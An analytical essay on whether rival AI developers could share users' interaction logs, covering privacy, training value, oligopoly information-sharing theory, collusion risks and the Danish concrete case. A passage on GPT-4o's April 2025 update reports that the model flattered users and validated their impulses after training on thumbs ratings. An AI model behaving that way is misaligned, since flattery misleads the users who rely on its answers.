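# Sharing user interaction logs between rival AI developers: who gains, and what opt-in consent would have to guarantee

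## What would be shared, between whom, and what counts as being better off

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep interaction logs, which record users' prompts, the model's answers and users' reactions (ratings, edits, retries or leaving), together with metadata such as the time and the device. Developers use these logs to find faults, catch abuse and train later models. Each developer ordinarily sees only its own logs, so several may duplicate the work of finding the same mistake.

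Economists have studied since the early 1980s whether competing firms gain by sharing information with each other, and whether their customers gain too. The answers depend on what kind of information the firms share and how they compete. Interaction logs are hard to fit into this literature because a single record can be several kinds of information at once.

### The anatomy of a log

In an invented but ordinary conversation, at 21:40 on a Tuesday, a subscriber in Leeds asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to her sister's employer. She names her sister, who has lupus and whose hours the employer wants to cut. The model's draft cites a law that Parliament has replaced. The subscriber clicks the thumbs-down button, rewrites the second paragraph herself and asks again. The new draft cites the same law. She types that a competitor's assistant got this right last week, then closes the window.

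| Field | Value for training a model | What it reveals about the market | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | High: a real task in a user's own words | What customers want help with | The user and her sister |
| Answer | High: contains the error | Where the product is weak | Repeats the details in the prompt |
| Rating | High: marks the answer as bad | Satisfaction, task by task | Nobody, taken alone |
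| Edits and retry | Highest: a worked correction | Tasks on which users lose patience | The user, through style and added facts |
| Time | Low | Daily peaks in demand | Helps to match the record with others |
| Account (name, email, IP address) | None | A customer whom a rival could approach | The user, directly |
| Subscription tier | Low | Willingness to pay | Nobody, taken alone |
| Details of other people | Low: an invented name would serve | Little | The sister, who decided nothing |

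Real logs are fuller than this. The data that the company lists in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated September 10, include the features a person uses, the feedback they submit, the people they interact with, their time zone and their device. Users of the cheaper plans, Free and Go, also leave a history of the advertisements they viewed. A small field can pull a large one along with it: when a Claude user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, as it explains in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

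A developer could remove much of the exposure by deleting the account, the time and the subscription tier before passing the record on, and would lose almost nothing useful for training. The thumbs-down is harder to handle because it is both training data, meaning a record that a developer uses to improve the model, and market information, meaning facts about demand, prices, costs or customers that help a firm decide how to compete. From a hundred thousand such ratings, even without names, a rival could learn which tasks the sender's product fails at and which customers are ready to leave. Filtering field by field cannot separate the two uses because both rely on the same rating.

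### What developers may do with logs today

The common arrangement in 2026 is that a developer trains on consumers' conversations unless the user objects, and leaves business customers' conversations alone unless the customer agrees. OpenAI sets out both defaults in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), dated March 13. Consumers can opt out, though only new conversations escape training. GitHub, the code-hosting company, adopted the same split for its Copilot assistant: from April 24 it trains on inputs, outputs, code snippets and their context from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opt out, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The French developer Mistral describes matching defaults in Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*

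Anthropic adopted this arrangement late. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, reports that until autumn 2025 Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had turned the setting on. Under the policy effective July 8, 2026, archived by the tracking service ConductAtlas, users have to opt out. Even if they do, Anthropic will use conversations that its systems flag for safety review and material that users report. Anthropic has since moved the policy's date to September 10, in a revision that, according to ConductAtlas, mainly rewrote the disclosures for South Korea.

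Google's Keep Activity setting lets users control whether their chats are used to improve its AI models. Under Google's Gemini privacy notice of May 5 (Google, 2026), however, the activity settings do not govern its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Google uses chats for training by default, but it trains on audio and recordings of live video only if the user ticks a box. Ticking the box is opt-in consent, meaning permission that exists only if the user actively gives it. Most training on chats relies on something weaker. In Europe, OpenAI bases this training on its own legitimate interests and those of others, not on consent, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated August 24. It does ask users to agree to personalised advertising. A later section covers what the law requires of consent.

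Retention varies more than the defaults do:

- OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for safety, legal duties and material it has already de-identified for training.
- Anthropic also deletes within 30 days of the user's request. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it may keep de-identified chats for up to five years where the user allows training. Chats flagged as violations stay for up to two years, and the scores that its classifiers gave them for up to seven.
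- Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks 3 or 36. Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, whatever the user deletes, as Notebookcheck reported from Google's notice.

Business logs would mostly fall outside any exchange. Anthropic normally deletes inputs and outputs from its API, the interface through which other firms build on its models, within 30 days (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). A business that wants Anthropic to train on its data can switch on Development Partner Mode (*Service Specific Terms*). The business makes that choice, not the employee who typed the prompt, because Anthropic treats the customer as the party in control of the data for Team and Enterprise accounts. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days for safety reasons, even for organisations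 that had negotiated zero retention. Its stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*).

None of this yet involves a competitor. OpenAI comes closest to naming one when it says it may share personal data, including information about a user's interactions, with "industry peers". The purposes it lists are legal duties, breaches of its terms, fraud, safety and the protection of rights, and do not include training a peer's model. OpenAI also allows itself to share de-identified data with third parties, for instance to help improve its own services. A lawyer might argue that this covers a swap of logs, since the logs OpenAI received would improve ChatGPT. Anthropic promises in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it does not sell users' data. But according to the text that ConductAtlas holds, it reserves the right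 to disclose personal data when an individual permits or directs it to, and an opt-in exchange could rely on that clause. Users can also transfer records themselves. OpenAI lists a right to transfer one's data to a third party, which outside Europe depends on where the user lives, and Google counts imported chats as part of a user's Gemini activity.

### Ways to share

The shared subset is the part of a developer's logs that a rival receives, whether the developer, a rule or users' consent determines what it includes. It could be shared in several forms. Raw records, which contain everything in the table above, are the most useful and the most dangerous.

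De-identified records lack names, account numbers and similar identifiers, but someone may still be able to link a record back to its person, which is called re-identification. In the case of the sister in Leeds, lupus, the city and a dispute over hours might be enough for a colleague to recognise her. De-identification can also make deletion harder, because once a developer has cut the tie between a chat and an account, it may no longer be able to find the chat when the user asks for it to be deleted. Notebookcheck gives this as the reason Google keeps reviewed chats for three years, and OpenAI's exception for de-identified training material has the same effect. If a user's de-identified chats had gone to a rival, the user would have to ask both companies to delete them, and quite possibly neither could find them.

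Summaries are counts and averages, such as the share of employment letters that users rated badly. They expose hardly anyone if the groups are large. But they are of very little use for training a model, and almost all the information in them is about the market. The form of sharing that best protects users' privacy may therefore be the one competition authorities would like least.

In joint training, usually called federated learning, each developer computes on its own machines how its logs would change a common model, and shares only the resulting changes to the model's numbers. Neither developer reads the other's conversations, though a trained model can sometimes reproduce fragments of its training data. Users would again have difficulty withdrawing their data. Anthropic already tells its own users, in *How long do you store my data?*, that turning the setting off does not remove their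 data from models it has trained.

### Who is better off

A developer is better off when its profit, revenue minus cost, rises. A user is better off when her consumer surplus rises, which is the most she would pay for the product minus what she does pay. Suppose the subscriber in Leeds would pay up to $30 a month and pays $20, so her surplus is $10. Sharing then makes the assistant worth $36 a month to her. If the price rises to $24, her surplus is $12 and she has gained. If it rises to $28, her surplus is $8 and she is worse off, even though the product is better. Any loss of privacy also reduces her surplus. If she would pay $3 a month to keep a second company from learning about her sister's illness, her surplus at the $24 price is $9 rather than $12. For users who pay nothing, advertisements and usage limits take the place of the price.

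A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. This is a stricter test than a rise in the total, which can happen even when some people lose a lot, as long as others gain more. The test may be impossible to meet across hundreds of millions of users, and opt-in consent looks attractive partly because people who expect to lose can refuse. But refusing doesn't protect them from a price rise that follows from other people's consent, and opt-in consent gives no say to people whom users mention in their conversations, such as a sister.

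The participation constraint requires that each party expect to do at least as well by joining an arrangement as by staying out. It is easily confused with the Pareto test, which compares each party's position with the one it had before anyone shared. Suppose three developers each earn 100. If two of them pool their logs, the third will earn 85 if it stays out and 92 if it joins. It joins willingly but earns less than it did before anyone shared. Agreement by all the developers therefore wouldn't prove that all of them gained, let alone that their users did.

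### Two models of competition

In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose how much to sell, and the total determines the price. The model suits industries where firms must build capacity before they sell, which arguably includes AI, because developers must commit to data centres years ahead. Suppose two firms face a price of 100 minus the total quantity they sell, and each unit costs 10 to supply. A firm that expects its rival to sell *q* does best by selling (90 − *q*)/2. In equilibrium each sells 30, and neither can earn more by changing its own quantity. The price is then 40, each firm makes a profit of 30 × 30 = 900, and consumer surplus is 60²/2 = 1,800. A monopolist would have sold 45 at a price of 55.

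Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms more often set prices and let customers decide how much to buy. If the two products are identical, either firm can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of 10. Profit disappears and consumer surplus rises to 90²/2 = 4,050. With the same firms, costs and customers, the results are very different depending only on whether the firms choose quantities or prices.

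AI assistants are not identical, and substitutability, written γ, measures how readily users replace one developer's product with another's. It ranges from 0, where demand for each product is independent of the other and each firm is a monopolist charging 55, to 1, where the products are interchangeable. In the standard linear model, the price a firm can get is 100 minus its own quantity minus γ times its rival's. When firms compete in prices, the equilibrium price is (100(1 − γ) + 10)/(2 − γ), which is 40 at γ = 0.5 and about 18 at γ = 0.9. Each firm's profit falls from 1,200 to roughly 350 over that range. When firms compete in quantities instead, the price falls much less, from 46 to 41.

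How much a developer loses when its logs improve a rival's product depends on γ. If the two products barely compete, the developer loses almost nothing. If users switch as easily as the subscriber in Leeds, who had already tried a competitor's assistant, fixing the rival's mistakes with shared logs also draws customers away from the developer. Sharing may also change γ, since models that learn from the same records could become more alike.

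Sharing logs raises two questions. The first is whether there is any subset of the logs that both developers and the users concerned would accept sharing, when each compares it with not taking part. The second is whether users can trust the developers' promises about who receives that subset, for what purpose, for how long, and what happens when someone withdraws. The two questions depend on each other because, under opt-in consent, users who do not believe the promises will not opt in, and the developers will have nothing to exchange.

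## How much a rival's logs would improve a model

The conversation in Leeds could improve a model in four ways. First, the developer can combine the subscriber's thumbs-down with many other ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use those predictions as a reward signal to adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Second, the developer can pair the paragraph she rewrote with the draft she rejected, to train the assistant to make text like hers more likely and text like the draft less likely. Third, the developer can run her prompt on every new version to check whether the assistant relies on the old law again. Fourth, her request adds coverage, because few people ask about lupus, working hours and a recently replaced statute together.

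A developer can build a test case from one record but needs thousands for a reward signal, because single ratings are erratic. The prompt and the user's correction keep most of their value for a rival, but the rating alone loses much of its value. A thumbs-down on ChatGPT's answer concerns that answer, which Claude might never have given, so Anthropic would have to run the prompt through Claude and find some other way to judge the result.

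### The learning curve

A learning curve relates the amount of data a developer has to the quality of its model. A common form is

c(n) = a + b/n^β

Here *n* is the amount of data and *c* is the model's error rate. The constant *a* is the error that no amount of data would remove, *b* sets the size of the error that data can remove, and β sets how fast that removable error shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose a developer's current logs count as *n* = 1, with *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%. The model then gets 15% of requests wrong.

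| Data, as a multiple of present logs | Error rate if β = 1 | Error rate if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 6.0% |

Doubling the data halves the removable part of the error at β = 1 but cuts it by only 29% at β = 0.5, where the developer needs four times the data to halve it.

On this curve, the developer with fewer logs learns more from an exchange. If a developer with *n* = 1 pools its logs with one that has *n* = 9, both end up with 10. At β = 0.5, the small developer's error rate falls from 15% to 8.2%, and the large one's from 8.3% to 8.2%. At β = 1, the small developer's error rate falls by 9 percentage points and the large one's by 0.1. But the formula treats every record as equally informative, and real user feedback is much less uniform.

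### Training on real conversations

Academic researchers have already done something close to training on a rival's logs. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on 14,000 conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their method doesn't require anyone to label the data. The model computes how likely each word of the logged answer is given the conversation so far, then does so again with the user's next message included. If the user had asked for a yes or no and then complained about getting a whole sentence, the surplus words become less likely in the second calculation, and training makes the model less likely to produce them.

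Training on the logs produced mostly small gains. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, went from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, it went from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The training conversations came from a filtered collection that keeps about 3% of the original logs, chosen because users complained or asked for revisions. When the researchers used 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval shrank by nearly half, and the model became slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

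They also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an outdated model, and users had shown some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The useful part of these logs was the users' follow-up messages. If the rival had the better model, its answers might well be worth imitating, and the rival would then have a reason to leave them out of any shared subset.

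Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results from two public collections of conversations. They used the content of users' feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as whether it was positive or negative. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer and more complex requests, where one might have hoped users' corrections would help most.

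Users typically leave without giving explicit feedback, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes, so much of a log doesn't show whether the answers were good. A closed window may mean that the user got what she wanted or that she gave up. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a method in which a language model turns users' replies into rules for better answers and discards replies that change the subject. A satisfied user who suggests nothing contributes no rule. The number of conversations useful for this kind of learning may therefore be far smaller than the number a developer holds.

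Feedback can also make a model worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models do simulated shopping and customer-service tasks each day, then trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. One version of the judge relied on users' reactions and misclassified polite resignation as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version interpreted the reactions correctly, but customers in the customer-service tasks could not see whether the agent had done what it promised, and 80% of the attempts the judge accepted there were failures for which the customer had said thank you. The users were simulated, so the percentages may not apply to real users. But real users very probably also accept failures they cannot detect, since the subscriber in Leeds could complain about the replaced law only because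 she knew that Parliament had replaced it.

OpenAI met a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

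A rival's ratings would hardly have helped, because the rival's users presumably enjoy agreement too. More ratings reduce the random error in an estimate of what users like, but not the gap between what users like and what is good for them. That gap is part of *a* in the learning curve, the part that no amount of data removes.

### The better-measured case of web search

Economists have studied the value of logs more directly for search engines, which learn from users' queries and clicks. The findings seem at first to contradict each other.

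Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied search engines that began keeping data for less time under pressure from European regulators. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If old logs made results more accurate, more users should have had to search again after the cuts. The researchers measured the share of British users who went straight from one search site to another, and compared it with the share at engines that had not changed their policies. They found no measurable loss of accuracy.

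*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries with the same algorithm at twelve levels of data, from 0.1% of its click records to all of them. Human raters, who did not know where the results came from, scored a sample. For popular queries, quality stopped rising at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was still rising at 100%, and Cliqz did much worse than Google.

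The type of data matters as well as the amount. Using logs from Yahoo, Schäfer and Sapi (*Complementarities in learning from data*, 2023) found that a search engine learns faster from additional users when it has longer histories of each of them. Removing the link between a user's records to protect privacy therefore also removes some of their value.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much Google's click data would improve Bing's results. The researchers took 43,991 search terms for which Bing had no record from the previous year and followed each for a year as searches accumulated. They measured quality by the share of users who clicked the top result, and counted only changes that came from Bing putting a different link on top. The estimated curve is close to a logarithm, so every doubling of the data adds roughly the same amount.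 Going from 300 to 1,900 searches adds 1.5 percentage points, a little over half a point per doubling. With Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulation, the two companies' market shares barely move and the average user gains about one cent a year. The researchers call this part speculative because it extrapolates from new queries to popular ones. Microsoft, which supplied the logs, would have welcomed a large estimate, and one of the economists has done litigation consulting for Google.

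Most of the disagreement arises because the studies varied different things. In 2010, Bing began deleting the internet address attached to a query after six months. At least in Bing's case, then, Chiou and Tucker tested the value of knowing who had typed an old query, and a search engine can lose that information and still know which links people clicked. Their measure, whether users search again, is also coarse because it misses users who settle for a mediocre result. Klein and colleagues removed the click counts, at a company so small that its rare queries came up about once a week. Bing starts with much more data, so a given change in the amount probably affects its results less.

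Studies that measure the same thing roughly agree. Allcott and colleagues compare their curve with earlier work. For an increase from 300 to 1,900 searches, they estimate a gain of 1.5 points, compared with about 2 in He and colleagues (2017). For an increase from 1 search to 5,000, they estimate 6.1 points, compared with 3 to 5 in Schäfer and Sapi. The main dispute is whether an improvement of this size would change the market, which now matters in practice because of the orders requiring Google to share search data.

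*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studies a Chinese technology company that had been mixing the market leader's search suggestions with its own. For 108 days, the company withheld the leader's suggestions from a random part of a group of more than 2.3 million users. Clicks on suggestions fell by 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but by only about 4% in the last few weeks, apparently because the company's own data had begun to make up for the loss. A short trial would have overstated the value of the leader's suggestions by a factor of two. Relying on them also seems to have slowed the company's own learning. The company received suggestions but no logs, though, so the result applies more to sharing model outputs than to sharing logs.

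Language models probably depend less on any single record than search engines do. A search engine has to learn which link suits the query "reduced hours lupus employer" largely from people who typed something similar, but a language model that has learned to check whether a law is still in force can do so for requests that don't appear in any logs.

### What a developer can use instead

Abbott and Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that user data give the large technology companies little lasting advantage in AI, because developers can license data, generate synthetic data or build better algorithms. Their best evidence is how quickly others caught up with GPT-4, which was clearly ahead in September 2023. By November 2024 seventeen laboratories had built better models, even though most chatbot users were still with OpenAI. This shows that a developer can match last year's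 leader without the leader's logs, but not how much faster it could have done so with them.

Paid experts can provide some of the information in user logs, and do it better. An employment lawyer would notice that a letter cited a law that had since been replaced, whereas most users would send the letter. But a developer has to pay the lawyer, while it gets logs as a by-product of people using its model. Logs are hardest to replace for finding failures that nobody at the company had thought of, because someone has to tell the lawyer which letters to examine.

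Automated feedback works best where a program can check the answer, such as by running tests on code. For such tasks, a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down adds little. Automated feedback is less dependable without an outside check. When Kongsilp's models judged their own work, they improved at first and then got worse. Synthetic data often starts from real logs. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes simulated users that can hold any number of practice conversations with an assistant, but the researchers trained them on conversations with real people. A developer that already has millions of its own conversations can build such simulators without a rival's help, which lowers the value of the rival's logs more than the value of its own.

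These substitutes have probably made a rival's logs much less valuable for mathematics and programming. The logs have lost less value for everyday requests such as the letter, where quality depends partly on tone and only the person asking knows the circumstances.

### New ground or more of the same

Whether a rival's records repeat a developer's own depends on who the rival's users are. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, assume that all competitors draw their records from the same population, so a rival's data add volume but not coverage. In their tests on hotel-booking data, sharing helped most when the prediction task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. Both results fit the learning curve, because a hard task leaves more error to remove, and two firms with equal amounts of data each double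 their data by sharing.

AI developers' users differ, and this can make an exchange of logs worth less. Suppose two developers have 10 units of data each, and the curve above, with β = 0.5, applies separately to coding and to legal letters. If each developer has 5 units of both, pooling cuts its error rate from 9.5% to 8.2%. If developer A instead has 9 units of coding and 1 of letters, and developer B the reverse, pooling cuts A's error rate on letters from 15% to 8.2%, but only a tenth of its users' requests are for letters. A's error rate on coding hardly changes. Averaged over the requests that A's users now make, its error rate falls from 9.0% to 8.2%, a smaller gain than in the first case.

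A's logs may contain few letters because its model writes them badly. People stop asking for things that an assistant does badly, as the subscriber in Leeds was about to, and A's present traffic then understates what its users would like from it. A could check this fairly easily by running a sample of B's prompts through its own model before agreeing to a larger exchange. Still, complementary logs improve a model most on the tasks for which people now go to the other company, so each developer would become better at serving its rival's customers.

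## Exchanging market information: the classical results, collusion and competition law

Logs that improve a rival's model also give the rival information about demand, which firms in other industries have long exchanged on its own. Typically a trade association collects sales figures from its members and sends back the total. *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby, 1988) reports a survey of 64 American associations, 24 of which ran such a programme. The US Justice Department sued several associations over the practice in the 1920s, and economists have argued ever since about whether it makes markets more competitive or less.

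### Two developers and an uncertain market

The formal theory dates from 1982, when Novshek and Sonnenschein asked whether rivals would tell each other what they knew about demand. Clarke, Vives, Gal-Or and Shapiro extended it over the next four years. An example with two developers illustrates most of the reasoning. As before, each has a cost of 10, and γ is 0.5, so the price each can get is *a* minus its own quantity minus half its rival's. Until now *a* was 100, but here it is 120 when demand is strong and 80 when demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. Developer A can tell from its logs whether demand is strong or weak, but developer B cannot.

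If the developers compete in quantities, A does best by selling (*a* − 10 − half of B's quantity)/2. Without A's information, B has to plan for average demand and sells 36 either way, so A sells 46 when demand is strong and 26 when it is weak. A's profit is the square of its quantity, so it earns 2,116 or 676, an average of 1,396. If A tells B what it knows, each sells 44 when demand is strong and 28 when it is weak. A's average profit then falls by 36 to 1,360, because B sells more when demand is strong, which is when each sale is worth most to A.

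If the developers compete in prices, each sells (*a*/2 − its own price + half its rival's price)/0.75. If A does not share what it knows about demand, B always charges 40, while A charges 45 when demand is strong and 35 when it is weak. If A shares it, both charge 46.67 when demand is strong and 33.33 when it is weak, and A's average profit rises from 1,233 to 1,259. A gains when demand is strong, because B's higher price lets A charge more too. A loses when demand is weak, because B cuts its price, but A then has fewer sales at stake.

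| | A's average profit | B's average profit | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, A keeps quiet | 1,396 | 1,296 | 1,994 |
| Quantities, A tells B | 1,360 | 1,360 | 2,040 |
| Prices, A keeps quiet | 1,233 | 1,200 | 2,617 |
| Prices, A tells B | 1,259 | 1,259 | 2,519 |

A and consumers have opposed interests in both halves of the table. When the developers choose quantities, B's extra supply arrives when people most want it, but when they choose prices, both charge more at those times.

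Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, proved the general result for two firms and linear demand. When the products are substitutes, sharing is a dominant strategy (best whatever the rival does) for firms that set prices, and concealing is dominant for firms that set quantities. Both results reverse for complements, products that people use together.

### Swapping is different from telling

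In the example, A shares information and gets nothing back. An exchange of logs would run both ways, so suppose that each developer is equally likely to be the one that learns about demand, and that they agree in advance to tell each other. If they compete on quantities and γ = 0.5, a developer loses 36 when it is the informed one and gains 64 when it is not, for an average gain of 14. If the products are identical (γ = 1), the loss is 56 and the gain 44, so neither would sign. The agreement breaks even at γ = 0.83.

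If both developers get noisy signals, the break-even point is between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on how accurate the signals are. *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri, 2007) restates the result that, for *n* firms, an industry-wide exchange is always profitable below 2/(*n* + 1) and never profitable above 2/(√*n* + 1). With four developers, those limits fall to 0.4 and 0.67, so the more developers there are, the more their products must differ for an exchange among all of them to be profitable.

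If quantity-setting firms with near-identical products lose money by swapping demand data, then firms that do swap it presumably have another motive, and one tradition in the literature treats the exchange itself as evidence of collusion. Kirby objected to this inference. She showed that steeply rising costs, like differentiated products, can make a swap profitable, because producing too much after misjudging demand is then more expensive and better information is worth more. With two firms selling identical products and the demand curve used here, a swap becomes profitable once the amount by which each extra unit raises the cost of the next passes a threshold somewhere between 0.41 and 1. Expected consumer surplus always rises in her model, so an exchange can leave both the firms and their customers better off on average. A developer whose data centres are nearly full may well have such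 steeply rising costs.

Currarini and Feri add that two firms out of several may profit from exchanging information privately even when an exchange among all of them would lose money. The pair's signals are correlated with everyone else's, so the two firms learn about the outsiders without telling them anything. In one of their examples, a third firm would like to join, but the first two have no reason to let it in.

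### Costs instead of demand

The results for demand information are reversed when firms exchange information about their own costs. A firm that sets quantities wants its rival to know when its costs are low, because the rival will then produce less. A firm that sets prices wants to hide this, because the rival would respond by lowering its own price. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found that sharing is the dominant strategy under Cournot competition and concealing is dominant under Bertrand competition. Shapiro (1986) also examined the exchange of cost information.

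By then the literature looked like a list of special cases. Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, put nearly all of them into one model and traced their differences to a few principles. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a survey by Currarini and Feri, explains that disclosure can inform a rival about the sender's circumstances and about the rival's own. Information about the sender's circumstances helps the sender. Information about the rival's own circumstances helps the sender if the firms' choices move together, as prices do, and hurts the sender if they move in opposite directions, as quantities do. Price competition with uncertain costs doesn't fit this pattern, because a rival's price also changes how many units the sender has to supply at its own cost.

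| What the firms swap | They compete in | Profits | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals about demand common to both | Quantities | Fall if the products are close substitutes, otherwise rise | Rises |
| Signals about demand common to both | Prices | Rise | Falls |
| Facts about each firm's own demand | Quantities | Rise | Falls |
| Each firm's own costs | Quantities | Rise | Falls |
| Each firm's own costs | Prices | Fall | Falls |

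The entries are averages for two firms with the linear demand used above. In the last three rows, one firm's circumstances are independent of the other's.

Logs contain information about both common demand and demand for a single developer's product. A surge in requests for employment letters is probably common to all assistants, whereas a run of thumbs-downs on letters that cite a replaced law concerns one developer. AI developers also compete on both price and quantity, since they post subscription prices and limit use when capacity is short. Over a few months the price model probably fits better, and in that model developers gain from sharing information about common demand while users lose. These gains and losses are small. Demand in the example swings by 20% in either direction, but no figure in the first table changes by more than 5% when A shares.

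### Binding promises and honest reports

All of these results assume that firms commit to sharing before they see their signals. If a firm could decide afterwards, its choice would reveal information. Suppose that quantity-setting firms can publish proof of their costs. The firm with the lowest costs publishes so that its rivals will produce less. Rivals then take silence as a sign of higher costs, so the firm with the next-lowest costs publishes too, and so on until nearly every firm has disclosed. Currarini and Feri note that this process can stop early if a silent firm might not know its own costs.

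The models also assume that firms report truthfully, but in the example A can gain by lying if B believes it. Suppose the developers compete in quantities and A tells B that demand is weak when it is strong. B sells 28 instead of 44, and A can then sell 48 and earn 2,304, compared with 1,936 if it had told the truth. If they compete on price instead, A can raise its profit from 726 to 948 by telling B that demand is strong when it is weak. Kirby defends the assumption on the grounds that firms may be able to check each other's reports and that no single firm can easily distort a total.

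A developer would find it harder to invent a million conversations than a sales figure, but it could easily choose which conversations to share. B can run any prompt it receives through its own model, but it cannot see the conversations that A left out. An agreement to share logs for years, signed before anyone knows what next year's logs will reveal, is a much stronger commitment than deciding each month what to send.

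### How shared data supports collusion

The analysis so far assumes that the two developers compete as hard as they can with the information they have. Exchanging data does far more harm if it helps them stop competing.

With *a* back at 100 and γ = 0.5, two developers competing on price each charge 40 and earn a profit of 1,200 a month. If both charged 55, each would earn 1,350, and consumer surplus would fall by 44%, from 2,400 to 1,350. That loss is more than ten times what users lost when price-setting rivals only learned about demand.

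Each developer would be tempted to cheat. While its rival charges 55, a developer that quietly lowers its own price to 43.75 earns 1,519 a month. Once the rival finds out, both go back to charging 40 and earning 1,200 each. Compared with staying at 55, cheating brings in an extra 169 each month it stays secret and costs 150 each month after that. Suppose a developer values next month's profit at 90% of this month's, because a new model might upset the market before then. Then cheating pays only if the rival takes at least seven months to find out.

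The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that collusion tends to break down if the firms involved can't detect each other's secret discounts. Recent data on a named firm's terms helps its rivals detect them sooner. It also helps firms agree on terms in the first place, which is hard when they sell many versions of a product to many kinds of customer. A year-old industry-wide average is of little use for either purpose.

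For an AI assistant the relevant terms go beyond the monthly price. A developer can compete by raising the number of messages that free users may send, or by giving cheaper plans a better model. Rivals can't easily observe this from outside, at least not for every kind of user. A stream of recent logs with times and subscription tiers would show it within days. If two developers had an understanding to keep free limits low, their logs would serve as the inspection system. (Developers could also write a contract that fixes their relative market shares, which the next section takes up.)

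### The Danish concrete case

The best-known natural experiment in this field comes from the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete. Makers published list prices and then gave individual customers confidential discounts, averaging 25% to 31%. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them plant by plant, roughly every quarter and with a delay of about three months. It hoped that building contractors would shop around and that prices would fall.

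*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for the two grades of concrete in the scheme instead rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. The change was sharpest around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, where prices rose by 20% to 25% between April and July, after the council published its first figures on April 8. The prices of the four local plants had varied by up to 30% around their mean, but by the end they varied by 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

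The dispute is over whether publication caused this. Construction was coming out of a recession, and concrete output rose by almost 20% in 1994, but Albaek and colleagues argue that higher demand, the obvious alternative explanation, is too weak. Output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity, so a capacity shortage in 1994 is unlikely. Wages hardly moved, and the price of cement, the main raw material, fell.

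The regional pattern also supports them. The increase was largest around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly the whole local market. It was much smaller in Copenhagen, where the council sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much anyway.

The study has one serious gap, which Albaek and colleagues admit. It has no prices from before January 1994, because the council refused access to its earlier data, and none from regions outside the scheme, for which no figures were publicly available. A price war that happened to end that spring could have produced the same jump. But that coincidence would have to explain the timing, the convergence and the differences between regions, and publication explains all three more simply. The council stopped publishing in December 1996.

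Two details of this case are relevant to sharing logs. The figures were about three months old when published, but that delay did not protect customers because terms in the market changed slowly. The concrete makers' own trade association did not collect members' selling prices, and Albaek and colleagues suggest that a firm which gives secret discounts would also misreport them. The council's figures were credible because they came from invoices. Logs resemble invoices in this respect, since a developer produces them in the course of business and not for its rivals' benefit.

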